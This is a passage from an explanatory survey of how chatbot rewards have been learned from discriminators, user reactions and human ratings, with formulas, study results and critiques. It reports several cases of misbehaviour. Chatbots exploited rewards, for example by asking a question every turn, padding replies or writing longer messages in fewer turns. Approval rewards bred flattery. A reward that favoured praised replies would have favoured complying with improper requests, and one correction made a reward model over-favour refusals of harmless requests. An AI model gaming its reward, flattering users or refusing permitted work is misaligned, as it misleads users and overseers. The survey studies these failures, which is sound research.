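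Ludwig also used the trained discriminator to choose between replies from two models, which amounts to best-of-N selection. The discriminator scores a reply by multiplying its ratings of the individual words. This favours short replies, because five words rated 0.9 each give a score of 0.59, while twenty give 0.12.

### Scoring a dialogue by its human replies

Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents*, scored whole dialogues and needed no machine-written replies. They took casual conversations between people and replaced some of one speaker's replies with lines picked at random from other conversations. A true reply counts +1 and a substitute −1, so a dialogue of *T* turns with *n* substitutes scores

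$$R = (T-n)-n = T-2n$$

In one conversation, speaker A says "i bet she appreciates that very much." The true reply is "she raised me right, i'm just like her," and the substitute is "is it bad that i hate pumpkins and trees?"

An eight-turn dialogue yields nine versions, with scores of 8, 6, 4 and so on down to −8. This procedure expanded the training set from 17,877 dialogues, averaging 7.35 turns, to 149,308. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, then learned to predict each dialogue's score. Each item was a sentence, represented by the average of its word vectors (lists of numbers that capture how words are used). Averaging discards word order, so the network could detect a change of subject but not scrambled words within a sentence.

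Cuayáhuitl and colleagues varied how much of the dialogue the network could read, from one sentence to 50, and trained it ten times at each length. Its predictions correlated weakly with the true scores at one or three sentences, moderately at five and strongly from ten upwards, with the best result at 25. They concluded that chatbots should take long histories into account, and criticised earlier rewards for using only two turns or two sentences.

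Part of this result follows from the labels, which count substitutes across the whole dialogue. The average dialogue has about 15 sentences, so a network given only three can't count the substitutes in the other twelve. Twenty-five sentences cover a typical dialogue, so using 50 would add little. The experiment shows how much text the network needs for this counting task, and people may need more or less to judge a conversation.

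These correlations are also with scores that a program generated, and nobody rated the dialogues. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues compared their result favourably with an earlier reward model's correlation of 0.40, but that model predicted people's ratings, which is a different and probably harder task.

In *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*, Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked 15 people to rate 500 dialogues from 1 to 5 for fluency, engagingness and consistency. The rewards correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 to 0.91 for all three qualities.

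That figure overstates how well the reward works. The 500 dialogues were 100 conversations in five versions each, one with the true human replies, one with random replies, and three with replies from different chatbots. Any measure that separates real conversations from scrambled ones would correlate strongly with ratings on such a set. Training a chatbot requires telling good conversations from mediocre ones, which a correlation within the three chatbots' dialogues would have tested better.

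At each turn, the chatbots chose from 20 human-written sentences, one of which was the true reply, rather than writing their own. The researchers grouped the training dialogues into 100 clusters and trained one chatbot on each. During a conversation, the reward predictor picked which of the 100 chatbots to follow.

| Chatbot, on unseen dialogues | Average dialogue reward | Chose the true reply first |
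|---|---|---|
| True human replies | 7.78 | 100% |
| 100 specialised chatbots | −2.89 | 31.7% |
| Network trained by imitation | −5.70 | 13.2% |
| One chatbot trained on everything | −6.48 | 8.3% |
| Random choice | −7.06 | 4.6% |

The judges ranked the three chatbots in the same order, and the specialised chatbots' lead over the imitation network was statistically significant for all three qualities. This agreement is better evidence for the reward than the correlation of 0.90, though it covers only three chatbots. The single chatbot trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the one trained by imitation, so the reward alone didn't produce the improvement.

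In another experiment, the training carried over poorly to new conversations. The chatbots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots Using Clustered Actions and Human-Likeness Rewards* (Cuayáhuitl, Choi and colleagues, 2019) chose from only three candidate replies. Their average rewards on the training dialogues were 3.3 and 3.7 in two set-ups, which correspond to choosing the true reply about three-quarters of the time. On unseen dialogues, the average fell to about −1.3, which corresponds to roughly 41%, compared with 33% for guessing. The networks were small and trained on modest data, and a current language model would almost certainly choose better. Both 2019 papers acknowledge that there was still no clear best reward function for chatbots.

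### Sounding human and talking well

A chatbot can earn a reward for sounding human with dull replies, because people are often dull. In the dialogue that Cuayáhuitl and colleagues present as an example of a perfect score, one reply to someone who loves horror films is "but a good movie is always good," which earns the same +1 as a witty reply would. Even an ideal discriminator discourages "I don't know" only while the chatbot says it more often than people do.

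Designers can respond by choosing livelier people for the chatbot to copy. Li and colleagues did something similar when they removed short replies and gave dull ones less weight. But someone then has to decide which human conversations are good, a decision the reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

A more convincing defence is that human conversation was a good target for the chatbots of the time. In See and colleagues' experiment, people enjoyed talking to human partners more than to any version of the chatbot. If that chatbot had learned to copy people, it would have asked fewer questions than users liked, but the conversation would still have been better overall. The defence weakens as chatbots improve, because a human-likeness reward doesn't encourage a chatbot to become more enjoyable to talk to than the people in the data.

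Random substitutes are also easy to spot. A question about pumpkins and trees is a much cruder mistake than the ones a chatbot usually makes, such as giving a bland answer or contradicting itself. A reward trained on random lines mainly measures whether a reply belongs in the conversation. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues suggested taking substitutes from similar dialogues, which would make them harder to spot. Li and colleagues' method has an advantage here because its negative examples are the chatbot's own replies, which change as the chatbot changes.

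Even a perfect imitation of a person may be unsuitable for a chatbot. When asked how long it had had "this falling sickness", the chatbot trained by imitation replied, "I'm not a doctor", and the adversarially trained one replied, "A few months, I guess." The second reply is better film dialogue, but it could mislead a user who took it seriously, because a program has no illness. A designer could add a separate penalty for false claims about having a body or a past. The discriminator won't penalize these claims, because people often make them truthfully.

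### The return of the reward for simulated users

Developers largely abandoned this kind of training after large language models arrived, according to *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026). It has returned for programs that simulate users, which developers need to test and train chatbots without real people. Dull messages are acceptable from these programs. In the real conversations that Gul and colleagues studied, a third of the users' messages only repeated things they had already said, and a realistic simulator should do the same.

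Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, simulated users of a mental health chatbot. Their discriminator gives a probability *p* that the user is real after each of the user's messages, and the reward is the change in its log-odds:

$$r_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

When the reward is the log-odds, raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the reward, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.75. Log-odds also preserve differences between bad messages. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 are almost equal as rewards, but their log-odds differ by 2.3.

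Zhu and colleagues avoided policy gradients, which they blamed for the instability in the 2017 experiment. They took the two lowest-scoring messages in each simulated conversation, drew eight alternatives for each, and trained the simulator to prefer the best alternative to the worst. Then they trained a new discriminator and repeated the process. Team members who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked the real one 67% of the time before this training and 55% after three rounds (guessing would give 50%). The simulator also became more useful, as the correlation across 14 versions of the chatbot between failure rates with simulated users and with real users rose from 0.53 to 0.78.

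A language model can also act as the discriminator. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, showed a large language model a user's earlier messages and two possible next ones, one real and one simulated. The judge gave a score *s* from 1, if the real message seemed more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the simulated one did. The reward was

$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

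The cap at 5 removes any benefit from seeming much more human than the actual human. Wang and colleagues had seen this happen in early experiments. In a test with 360 participants, people picked the simulated message as the real one 57% of the time in chat and 50% in Reddit discussions, up from 49% and 41% before reinforcement learning.

Gul and colleagues used a discriminator rather than a language-model judge to reward their user simulator for sounding natural. The discriminator is a small classifier that takes the user's messages and a description of what the user wants. It gives a reward of 1 if it rates the conversation as more likely real than simulated, and 0 otherwise. They argued that nobody could write instructions for a judge that covered all of naturalness, which includes wording, pace and the way one message follows from another. They also cited evidence that prompted models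 are poor at telling human text from AI text. Other rewards check that the simulator mentions everything the user wants and ends the conversation at the right time.

The team retrained the discriminator every 25 training steps. With a fixed discriminator, the simulator learned within 75 steps to earn the maximum reward by writing longer messages in fewer turns. The team then compared several naturalness rewards by counting the conversations that at least one of three AI-text detectors classified as human-written.

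| Naturalness reward | Fooled at least one detector |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.2% |
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% |
| Language-model judge choosing between real and simulated | 24.5% |
| Language-model judge scoring from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% |

Using either judge as the reward gave worse results than using no naturalness reward. Two of the three detectors resemble the discriminator used in training, which could bias the comparison in its favour, but Pangram, a general-purpose detector, gave the same result. The retrained discriminator mostly preserved naturalness that the simulator already had. In the strictest test, which used a detector trained specifically on each simulator, the average estimated probability that a simulated conversation was real fell from 25.3% before reinforcement learning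 to 9.4% afterwards, while real conversations scored 96.4%.

Wang and colleagues' success with a language-model judge doesn't necessarily contradict this. They trained on single messages with the user's history in view, and people made the final judgments. In most conditions, those people were no better than a language model at spotting the simulated message, and often worse. A simulator could therefore fool them and still be caught by a trained detector.

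Gul and colleagues argue that the judges fail because naturalness is a property of a whole collection of conversations, and a judge can't infer it from instructions or a few examples. The formula for the ideal discriminator supports this explanation, because its score depends on how often the simulator says something compared with how often people do. A polite, complete opening message looks human on its own. It becomes evidence of a simulator only when nearly every conversation starts that way, and a judge that reads one conversation at a time can't detect that pattern.

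## Rewards learned from what users do

A discriminator can reward a chatbot for passing as human, but its score doesn't show whether anyone enjoyed the conversation. Users give some evidence of that when they laugh at a joke, type a long answer, ask for a different reply or close the app. Developers can record these signals without paying anyone to label them.

User signals also come from people who chat for their own reasons and can leave at any moment, unlike crowdworkers, who are paid to chat. Users also far outnumber the crowdworkers any researcher could hire. Chai Research, whose chat app has millions of daily users, assembled 50 million partial conversations to train reward models (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*).

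### Signs of enjoyment in a user's reply

An early version of this approach read the signals from what users typed. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 chatbots on a website and logged 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies. They then scored each logged reply in seven ways and added up the scores:

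$$r = 0.157\,r_{\text{question}} + 0.153\,r_{\text{laughter}} + 0.148\,r_{\text{words}} + 0.142\,r_{\text{sentiment}} + 0.142\,r_{\text{mood}} + 0.138\,r_{\text{similarity}} + 0.120\,r_{\text{length}}$$

For sentiment, a model trained on Twitter posts predicted which of 64 emojis would suit the user's message. The researchers gave each emoji a weight, so that cheerful ones raised the score and angry ones lowered it. The mood term rewarded conversations in which the user's happiest message came after the unhappiest one. The laughter term counted how many times "ha" appeared in the user's message, and the words term measured how much the user typed. The other two terms rewarded the chatbot, regardless of the user's reaction, for asking questions and for staying close in meaning to what the user had just said.

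Conversation length needed a rule for dividing the credit among replies. In a conversation of *N* turns, the reply at turn *n* received

$$r_{\text{length}} = \gamma^{\,N-n}N$$

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With a γ of 0.5, the value the team used in training, the ninth reply of a ten-turn conversation earns 5 points and the first earns about 0.02. Most of the credit for a long conversation therefore goes to the replies just before the user left, which are the ones most likely to have put the user off.

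A year later, the team chose its signals more systematically. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) computed 30 candidate scores for 45,179 usable pairs. Users could also vote individual replies up or down. The team compared the scores of upvoted and downvoted replies and kept eight scores that agreed with the votes. It left out conversation length because it was no higher for upvoted replies.

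The votes decided which scores to include, and the researchers set each score's weight by hand. They tried three sets of weights and chatted with the resulting chatbots. They settled on 0.15 for each of two repetition penalties and two measures of similarity to the user's message, and 0.10 for each of the other four scores.

This makes the reward partly handwritten. In 2019, about 70% of the weight was on things the user did. In 2020, only 20% was on the user's reactions, measured by sentiment and laughter. The rest was on properties of the chatbot's reply, much as in the 2016 formula, but this time the researchers had first checked those properties against users' votes.

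### Learning from a fixed log

Jaques and colleagues wanted to train a chatbot on recorded conversations and test it before anyone talked to it. They cited a Microsoft chatbot that began praising Hitler within a day of its public release in 2016. Training on recorded conversations also lets researchers design a new reward later and apply it to the same data.

The policy-gradient method needs replies from the chatbot in training, but the log held replies from dozens of other chatbots. The team therefore used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each possible next word:

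$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here *s* is the conversation so far, *a* is the next word, *r* is the immediate reward, and *s*′ is the conversation with that word added. The value of a word is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best word that could follow.

The highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Suppose three possible words are each worth exactly 1, and the network's estimates are 0.6, 1.1 and 1.6. The maximum is 1.6, so the program favours the word it overrates most. These chatbots chose from 20,000 words, and a log of this size has no examples of most of them in most situations. A chatbot learning from live conversations would try the overrated word, get a lower reward than expected and correct the estimate, but one learning from a fixed log can't test the word.

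Without a safeguard, the chatbot learned to ask a question every turn and to fill every reply to the maximum length, with phrases such as "you want to talk to you about you". Two changes helped. The program made several estimates of each future value, with random parts of the network switched off, and used the lowest. It also applied a KL penalty, maximising

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{c} - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

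where *q* is the trained policy, *p* is the starting model and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. For a single reply *y*, the best policy has a simple form, with *q*(*y*) proportional to *p*(*y*) times *e* to the power *r*(*y*)/*c*. The team set *c* to 2. A reply that is a thousand times less probable than another under the starting model then needs 13.8 more points of reward to become equally likely, which rules out most nonsense.

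### What people thought of the trained chatbots

The researchers also trained a separate chatbot on each signal and paid workers to talk to each one. The workers rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, for a maximum total of 35. The 2020 experiment started from a simpler chatbot, so its scores can be compared only with each other.

| What the reward measured | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 |
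|---|---|---|
| Starting chatbot, no reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| User's positive sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Words the user typed | 13.70 | not tested |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | not tested |
| Users' votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| Questions from the chatbot | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Words shared with the user's message | not tested | 14.60 |
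| Little repetition by the chatbot | not tested | 15.48 |
| Chatbot's own positive sentiment | not tested | 12.05 |

Each total has a margin of error of about two points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. User sentiment was the best signal in 2019, but several others scored close to it in 2020. Rewarding similarity in meaning did badly in both years, as rewarding relatedness had for See and colleagues. The best reward of 2020 was a penalty on repetition, which isn't a user signal. The team attributed the middling results for votes to how seldom users pressed the buttons, even when told to.

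None of these rewards produced a chatbot that people rated above the one it started from. The chatbot trained on the weighted mixture in 2020 scored 11.30, lower than all the single-signal versions trained with the same method. Yet it had learned to get the reactions it was trained for, scoring 0.25 on a standardised scale of positive user reactions, compared with −0.04 for the starting chatbot.

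So people were friendlier to a chatbot that they rated lower. One logged exchange from 2019 suggests how this can happen. The chatbot said, "i'm sorry, but i'm glad to see what you think", and the user answered, "don't be sorry, you did a good job." The chatbot's message made little sense, but it drew a warm reaction because it sounded apologetic. Chatbots trained on these rewards became polite, cheerful and supportive, and people tend to answer such messages kindly whether or not they are interesting.

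Jaques and colleagues attributed the low ratings partly to repetition. With so little data, the trained chatbots kept returning to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. The chatbots were also small, with about 77 million parameters, and a current model would be much more fluent. But users would still be polite to a more fluent chatbot. The team also concluded that its rewards probably didn't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

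### Continuing, retrying and rating on a commercial app

Chai's experiments used far more data and simpler signals. The company's users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The experiments used GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

Irvine and colleagues trained a smaller model to estimate the probability that a reply was engaging, given the conversation so far. They tried three ways of labelling the training replies:

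- **Continuation.** The last *K* replies of a conversation get 0 and all earlier ones get 1. With *K* = 1, a reply gets 1 if the user answered it at all.
- **Retry.** A reply gets 0 if the user pressed a button asking for a different one, and 1 otherwise.
- **Stars.** The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. A reply gets 1 if it received at least a chosen number of stars.

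The continuation rule gives the least credit to the replies just before a user leaves, whereas the 2019 length reward gave those replies the most.

The company used these rewards for best-of-N selection among four candidate replies from GPT-J, without retraining the chatbot. A/B tests randomly assigned users to either this system or plain GPT-J. The most informative test ran for 30 days and compared three reward models, one predicting that the conversation would continue, one predicting that the user wouldn't retry, and one predicting both.

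| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All figures are relative to plain GPT-J. If 10% of its users were still active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%. The retention figures have margins of error of roughly 4.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the 12.6-point gap between predicting continuation and predicting no retry has a margin of about 6.3 points, so it is probably real. The 5.6-point gap between predicting no retry and predicting both could be due to chance.

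Star ratings helped less. Users gave four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, so the ratings offer little basis for telling good replies from excellent ones. Avoiding bad replies apparently mattered more than finding the best ones. A reward model that predicted at least three stars raised conversation length by 9.8%, and one that predicted at least two raised it by 8.7%, but one that predicted four stars raised it by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error.

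Every tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added about 5. The reward model also lengthened conversations with a version of GPT-J that other developers had fine-tuned. Conversation length did not depend only on the text, since delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%.

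These are live results from ordinary users, which is rare in this field, and the company released the conversations in anonymised form. But Chai was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in long conversations. Users who didn't pay could exchange only 70 messages a day, so an engaging chatbot would give them a reason to subscribe. The paper is also unfinished. Several numbers are missing, with the letter X in their place, and the text still contains a note to add an explanation. The abstract mentions gains in conversation length of up to 70%, but that figure appears in none of the tables.

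### Why longer conversations didn't bring the most people back

Predicting continuation was the best way to lengthen conversations because the model chose replies that users were likely to answer. But deciding to answer a message is different from deciding to come back a month later, and a user can answer a message without having liked it.

The labels can favour different replies. Suppose, as an invented example, that a provocative reply has a 95% chance of getting an answer, often an annoyed one, but only an 80% chance of avoiding a retry. For a warmer reply, the chances are 90% and 97%. A model that predicts continuation scores the provocative reply higher, while one that predicts no retry scores the warmer reply higher. A model that predicts both also favours the warmer reply, because its combined chance is 87%, against 76% for the provocative one, if the two events are independent.

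On this account, a retry is useful evidence because it shows that the user disliked the reply but wants to continue the conversation. The continuation label doesn't record whether the user liked the reply, since it is 1 for both an annoyed answer and a delighted one.

The company's results only partly support this explanation. All three models reduced retries by about 8%, and the model that predicted continuation reduced them slightly more than the others. If retention had risen simply because users saw fewer replies they disliked, the model that predicted no retry should have reduced retries the most. Perhaps the models prevented different retries, or perhaps some replies that prolong a conversation also make people less likely to return. Irvine and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

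The way the team measured conversation length further complicates the comparison. A few conversations ran to thousands of messages and made the average unstable, so the team counted only those of up to 100 messages. A reward that extended a conversation from 90 messages to 110 would therefore remove it from the average. The daily limit could also weaken the link between length and retention. Free users would reach the limit sooner if replies were more engaging, and being cut off might drive them away or give them a reason to return.

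Retention isn't a final measure of quality either. A later paper from the company, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), says that retention may not match the measures of true interest, and adds the average time spent per visiting user. This again measures how long people stay. Neither measure can settle whether engagement is a proper goal, because that is a question of values.

### Grading what the user writes next

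Language models can now read a user's next message for its meaning instead of counting its words or searching it for "ha". Most recent work uses WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs.

Users rarely give explicit feedback in these conversations. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% gave no explicit feedback on the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The researchers then graded messages on five levels: rejection, correction of an error, unclear, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. After leaving out most of the unclear messages, they had 186,000 graded examples.

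Their reward model learns the order of the four remaining grades without assuming that the steps between them are equal. For each reply *x*, it estimates the probability that the grade *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the reward is

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1 \mid x) + P(y>2 \mid x) + P(y>3 \mid x)$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6, between a correction and positive engagement.

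On standard tests, a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. On a test where the worse answer has the more impressive style, the eight-billion-parameter version of WildReward picked correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On a test of ordinary human preferences, it scored 62.5%, slightly below the best conventional model's 64.6%. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, which would train the model to give style less weight.

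They also used the smaller models' scores to study a serious fault in the data. When ChatGPT correctly refused a dangerous request, users often complained, and the complaint counted against the refusal. The team found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. The correction raised the rate at which the four-billion-parameter reward model preferred the proper refusal in dangerous cases from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also made the model favor refusals too much. On harmless requests, the rate at which it preferred the helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

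The reward was also useful for training. For each of about 20,000 prompts, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight replies, and the team trained it to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 55.7 to 63.5. Training with a conventional reward model raised it to 57.7.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained a Llama model using people's follow-up messages. In about a quarter of WildChat's user messages, people asked for another attempt and indicated what they wanted changed. The researchers had the model rewrite the original answer accordingly, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. When a user hadn't commented on an answer, the researchers summarised that user's preferences from earlier conversations. A reward model used the summary to score 64 candidate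 replies, and the Llama model learned to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one.

A language-model judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers. The starting model won 32.5% of the comparisons, the version trained on rewrites 52.0%, and the version trained with user summaries 51.3%. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained versions to the starting model in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

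However, most of that gain didn't come from what users said. When the model rewrote answers without seeing the feedback and then trained on those rewrites, it still reached 46.3%, so the feedback itself accounts for the remaining 5.7 points. The method also depended on an existing reward model to discard bad rewrites and poor prompts. User reactions were therefore useful when added to a learned reward, but they were too weak to replace it. Without this filtering, training on user feedback improved the main score by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points with it.

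Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with a separate reward model. After a user responds, the program asks the chatbot how probable each word of its earlier reply would have been if it had known what the user was going to say. The training signal for word *i* is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

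where *x* is the conversation before the reply, *o* is the user's next message and *y*₍<*i*₎ stands for the words of the reply so far. Suppose a chatbot asks "How old are you?" for the second time and the user answers, "You already asked me that." If the complaint lowers the probability of "old" from 0.50 to 0.10, the signal for that word is −1.61, and training makes it less likely in that position.

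The chatbot's own interpretation of a user's message determines how much a complaint counts, so designers don't have to assign it a point value. The method can therefore be only as good as that interpretation. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's creative writing score from 13.7 to 16.2 and its win rate on a general test from 49.3% to 51.9%. Some other models improved less or not at all.

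These results don't transfer directly to small talk. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 84.5% preferred serious, formal replies and only 4.9% preferred casual or funny ones. People using ChatGPT to fix an essay tell it what is wrong with the essay, whereas someone who finds a chatbot dull is more likely to change the subject or leave.

### How each signal can mislead

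Rewarding a chatbot for user replies or longer conversations favors any message that is hard to leave unanswered. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested user signals at Meta in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* and found that rewarding the chatbot when users replied produced the most controversial messages. Counting the words a user types has a related weakness, since an angry user may write a long message.

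Rewards based on sentiment and laughter have the opposite bias. A user who describes a death in the family will write sad messages however well the chatbot responds, so a chatbot rewarded for cheerfulness may learn to change the subject. The 2019 mood term partly addressed this by rewarding improvement in mood, but a conversation about grief can be good without ending happily.

Retries depend on the interface. Some users never notice the retry button, and others press it out of curiosity. Ratings and votes come only from users who choose to give them, and rewarding approval can encourage flattery. OpenAI found this in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update whose training had used thumbs-up data.

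Users also sometimes give written praise to replies that a chatbot should not have given. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of chats in which people mostly came to test and compare models. In both, the messages leading up to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users tended to praise a chatbot for not refusing an improper request, and they sometimes encouraged it to go further. A reward that simply favoured praised replies would therefore favour some that complied with improper requests.

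A follow-up question can count for or against a reply. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant question as a sign of engagement. Liu and colleagues count a request for information missing from the answer as negative feedback, and Jin and colleagues give "Could you provide more details?" as an example of dissatisfaction. Each reading is plausible, since a person may ask for more because an answer was interesting or because it was incomplete. Researchers still have to write instructions for how the classifier should label these questions.

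Some designers still set the reward values by hand. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), words such as "incorrect" and "redo" in the user's next message contribute −1 to the reward, while "thanks" and "continue" contribute up to +1. The program reduces the reward when the new message has little to do with the previous one, because it is then less clear what the user is reacting to.

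Methods that rely on the user's next message also get no training signal when the user doesn't reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to exclude about 6,000 of their initial 20,000 conversations because they had no follow-up message. Some of those users presumably got what they wanted, and others gave up. Chai's continuation label does take the user's leaving into account, but it marks the last reply as a failure in both cases, even if the user has said goodnight.

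"Thanks" is an especially unreliable signal because people say it to be polite. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models did simulated shopping tasks by day and trained overnight on the attempts a judge accepted. One judge, a classifier of users' reactions, labeled polite ways of giving up as approval. With this judge, the model collapsed after its first night of training in three of five runs. A version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict kept four of five runs close to the best achievable result for two weeks, but performance then declined because it accepted so few examples.

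In a customer-service test, the classifier labelled the reactions correctly, but training still went wrong because the simulated customers couldn't see whether the program had done what they asked. As a result, 80% of the attempts the program learned from were failures that the customers had thanked it for. Users making small talk are better judges because they can usually tell whether they enjoyed a reply, but they can't react to faults they don't notice. If a user believes a false story and thanks the chatbot for it, the chatbot gets the same signal as it would for a true story.

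## Rewards learned from ratings and comparisons

Researchers can ask people to judge replies directly instead of interpreting what users do. The researchers choose what the judges read and what question they answer, and can rewrite the instructions if the answers are unhelpful. Judges can also compare two replies to the same message, whereas a user normally sees only one.

In *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Asghar, Poupart and colleagues (2016) made an early argument for having people judge replies. They argued that designers of hand-written rewards try to capture the many subtle properties of conversation one at a time, while a person can consider them all at once. Their chatbot answered each message with five different replies. The user picked the best one or typed a better one, and the chatbot immediately trained to imitate that reply.

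One trainer worked through 200 messages in this way. Five judges then rated the chatbot's replies to reworded versions of 100 of them. The chatbot beat versions trained only on existing dialogue by 14 to 21% on three of four qualities. Other copies, trained on 100 choices each, became cheerful, gloomy or rude. The rude one answered "Buzz off" when a user asked how it felt, though nobody had written a formula for rudeness.

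The test was easy, because the judges saw only rewordings of messages from training. The method also needs a person present for every reply it learns from, and reinforcement learning may need scores for millions of replies. Later researchers therefore trained reward models on people's judgements to estimate how people would judge replies they had never seen.

### Rating replies from one to five

Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, built such a model for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams made chatbots for its voice assistant. In their system, MILABOT, 22 programs generated possible replies to each message. Some filled in hand-written templates, and others were neural networks trained on sources such as Reddit. A scoring network usually selected the reply to send.

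The training data consisted of 199,678 ratings from crowdworkers, who read up to four turns of a conversation and rated four candidate replies from 1 (inappropriate or senseless) to 5 (excellent). They rated only how appropriate each reply was overall, because people rarely agree on narrower qualities such as relevance.

The team still had to correct the ratings by hand. Crowdworkers tended to give high marks to generic replies, which are acceptable once but tiresome when repeated. The team thought these raters were judging too little of the conversation, so it changed every 5 to a 4 for four programs that mostly produced such replies. It also took a point off replies made up entirely of very common words.

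The scoring network read 1,458 features of the conversation and the reply, such as whether they shared words. It estimated the probability of each rating and averaged the ratings accordingly:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,P(\text{rating} = k)$$

These scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the crowdworkers' ratings, the figure that Cuayáhuitl and colleagues later compared with their own. The scores accounted for only about 16% of the variation in ratings, but they were still useful for choosing between replies. About 8% of the selected replies had an excellent rating, more than double the share for simple selection rules, although 46% had one of the two lowest ratings.

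Serban and colleagues wanted to satisfy users rather than crowdworkers, so they built a second reward model. Users could score a conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended, and the team had 4,340 scored conversations. They fitted a linear regression on 23 features to predict those scores from a single point in the conversation. The features included the first model's estimates, the length of the reply, and signs that the user was annoyed or confused.

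This model predicted users' scores only slightly better than always guessing the average, with an average squared error of 0.96 compared with 0.99. Its rank correlation with the scores was 0.19. A user's score depends on the whole conversation, and one misheard sentence near the end could ruin that score. The data also left out users who quit without giving a score, who were probably less satisfied.

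The team then tested six ways of choosing replies, each on about 200 real users. The baseline was a rule that used the reply from Amazon's question-answering service if there was one, and otherwise used a reply from a template program.

| How the system chose replies | Crowdworkers' rating of chosen replies | Users' score for the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 2.25 | 2.86 |
| Highest predicted crowd rating | 2.63 | 2.80 |
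| Network trained to match predicted user scores | not tested | 2.74 |
| Reinforcement learning on users' actual scores | 2.61 | 2.86 |
| Reinforcement learning on predicted user scores | not tested | 2.84 |
| Reinforcement learning on predicted crowd ratings, in simulated conversations | 2.64 | 3.15 |

Crowdworkers clearly liked the replies chosen for having the highest predicted rating, but users liked the conversations no better than those produced by the simple rule. The most successful version used the same predicted ratings as its reward but also learned to look ahead. Its simulator sorted conversations into 60 types by the kind of message the user had sent, the user's mood and whether the message was generic. Another set of networks predicted which type would follow each reply. This version gave riskier replies, offering facts and news where the others gave safe, generic answers.

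The result suggests that ratings of single replies become more useful when training also accounts for how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, but the evidence is weak. Each user score has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the lead of 0.29 over the simple rule has a margin of about 0.3. The winner was also the best of six, which makes a lucky result more likely. In two later tests, the winner scored 2.92 against 3.06 and then 3.06 against 3.03 for the version trained on users' actual scores, and neither difference was statistically significant. The two versions trained on predicted user scores never beat the simple rule.

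### How comparisons become a score

Ratings are comparable only if people use the scale in the same way. One person's 3 may be another's 4, and the same person may become stricter over an afternoon. Asking people which of two replies is better avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether both were bad.

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each reply, so researchers have to turn choices into scores. Most use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert sets it out, each item *i* has a hidden strength *p*ᵢ above zero, and the probability that a judge prefers it to item *j* is its share of their combined strength:

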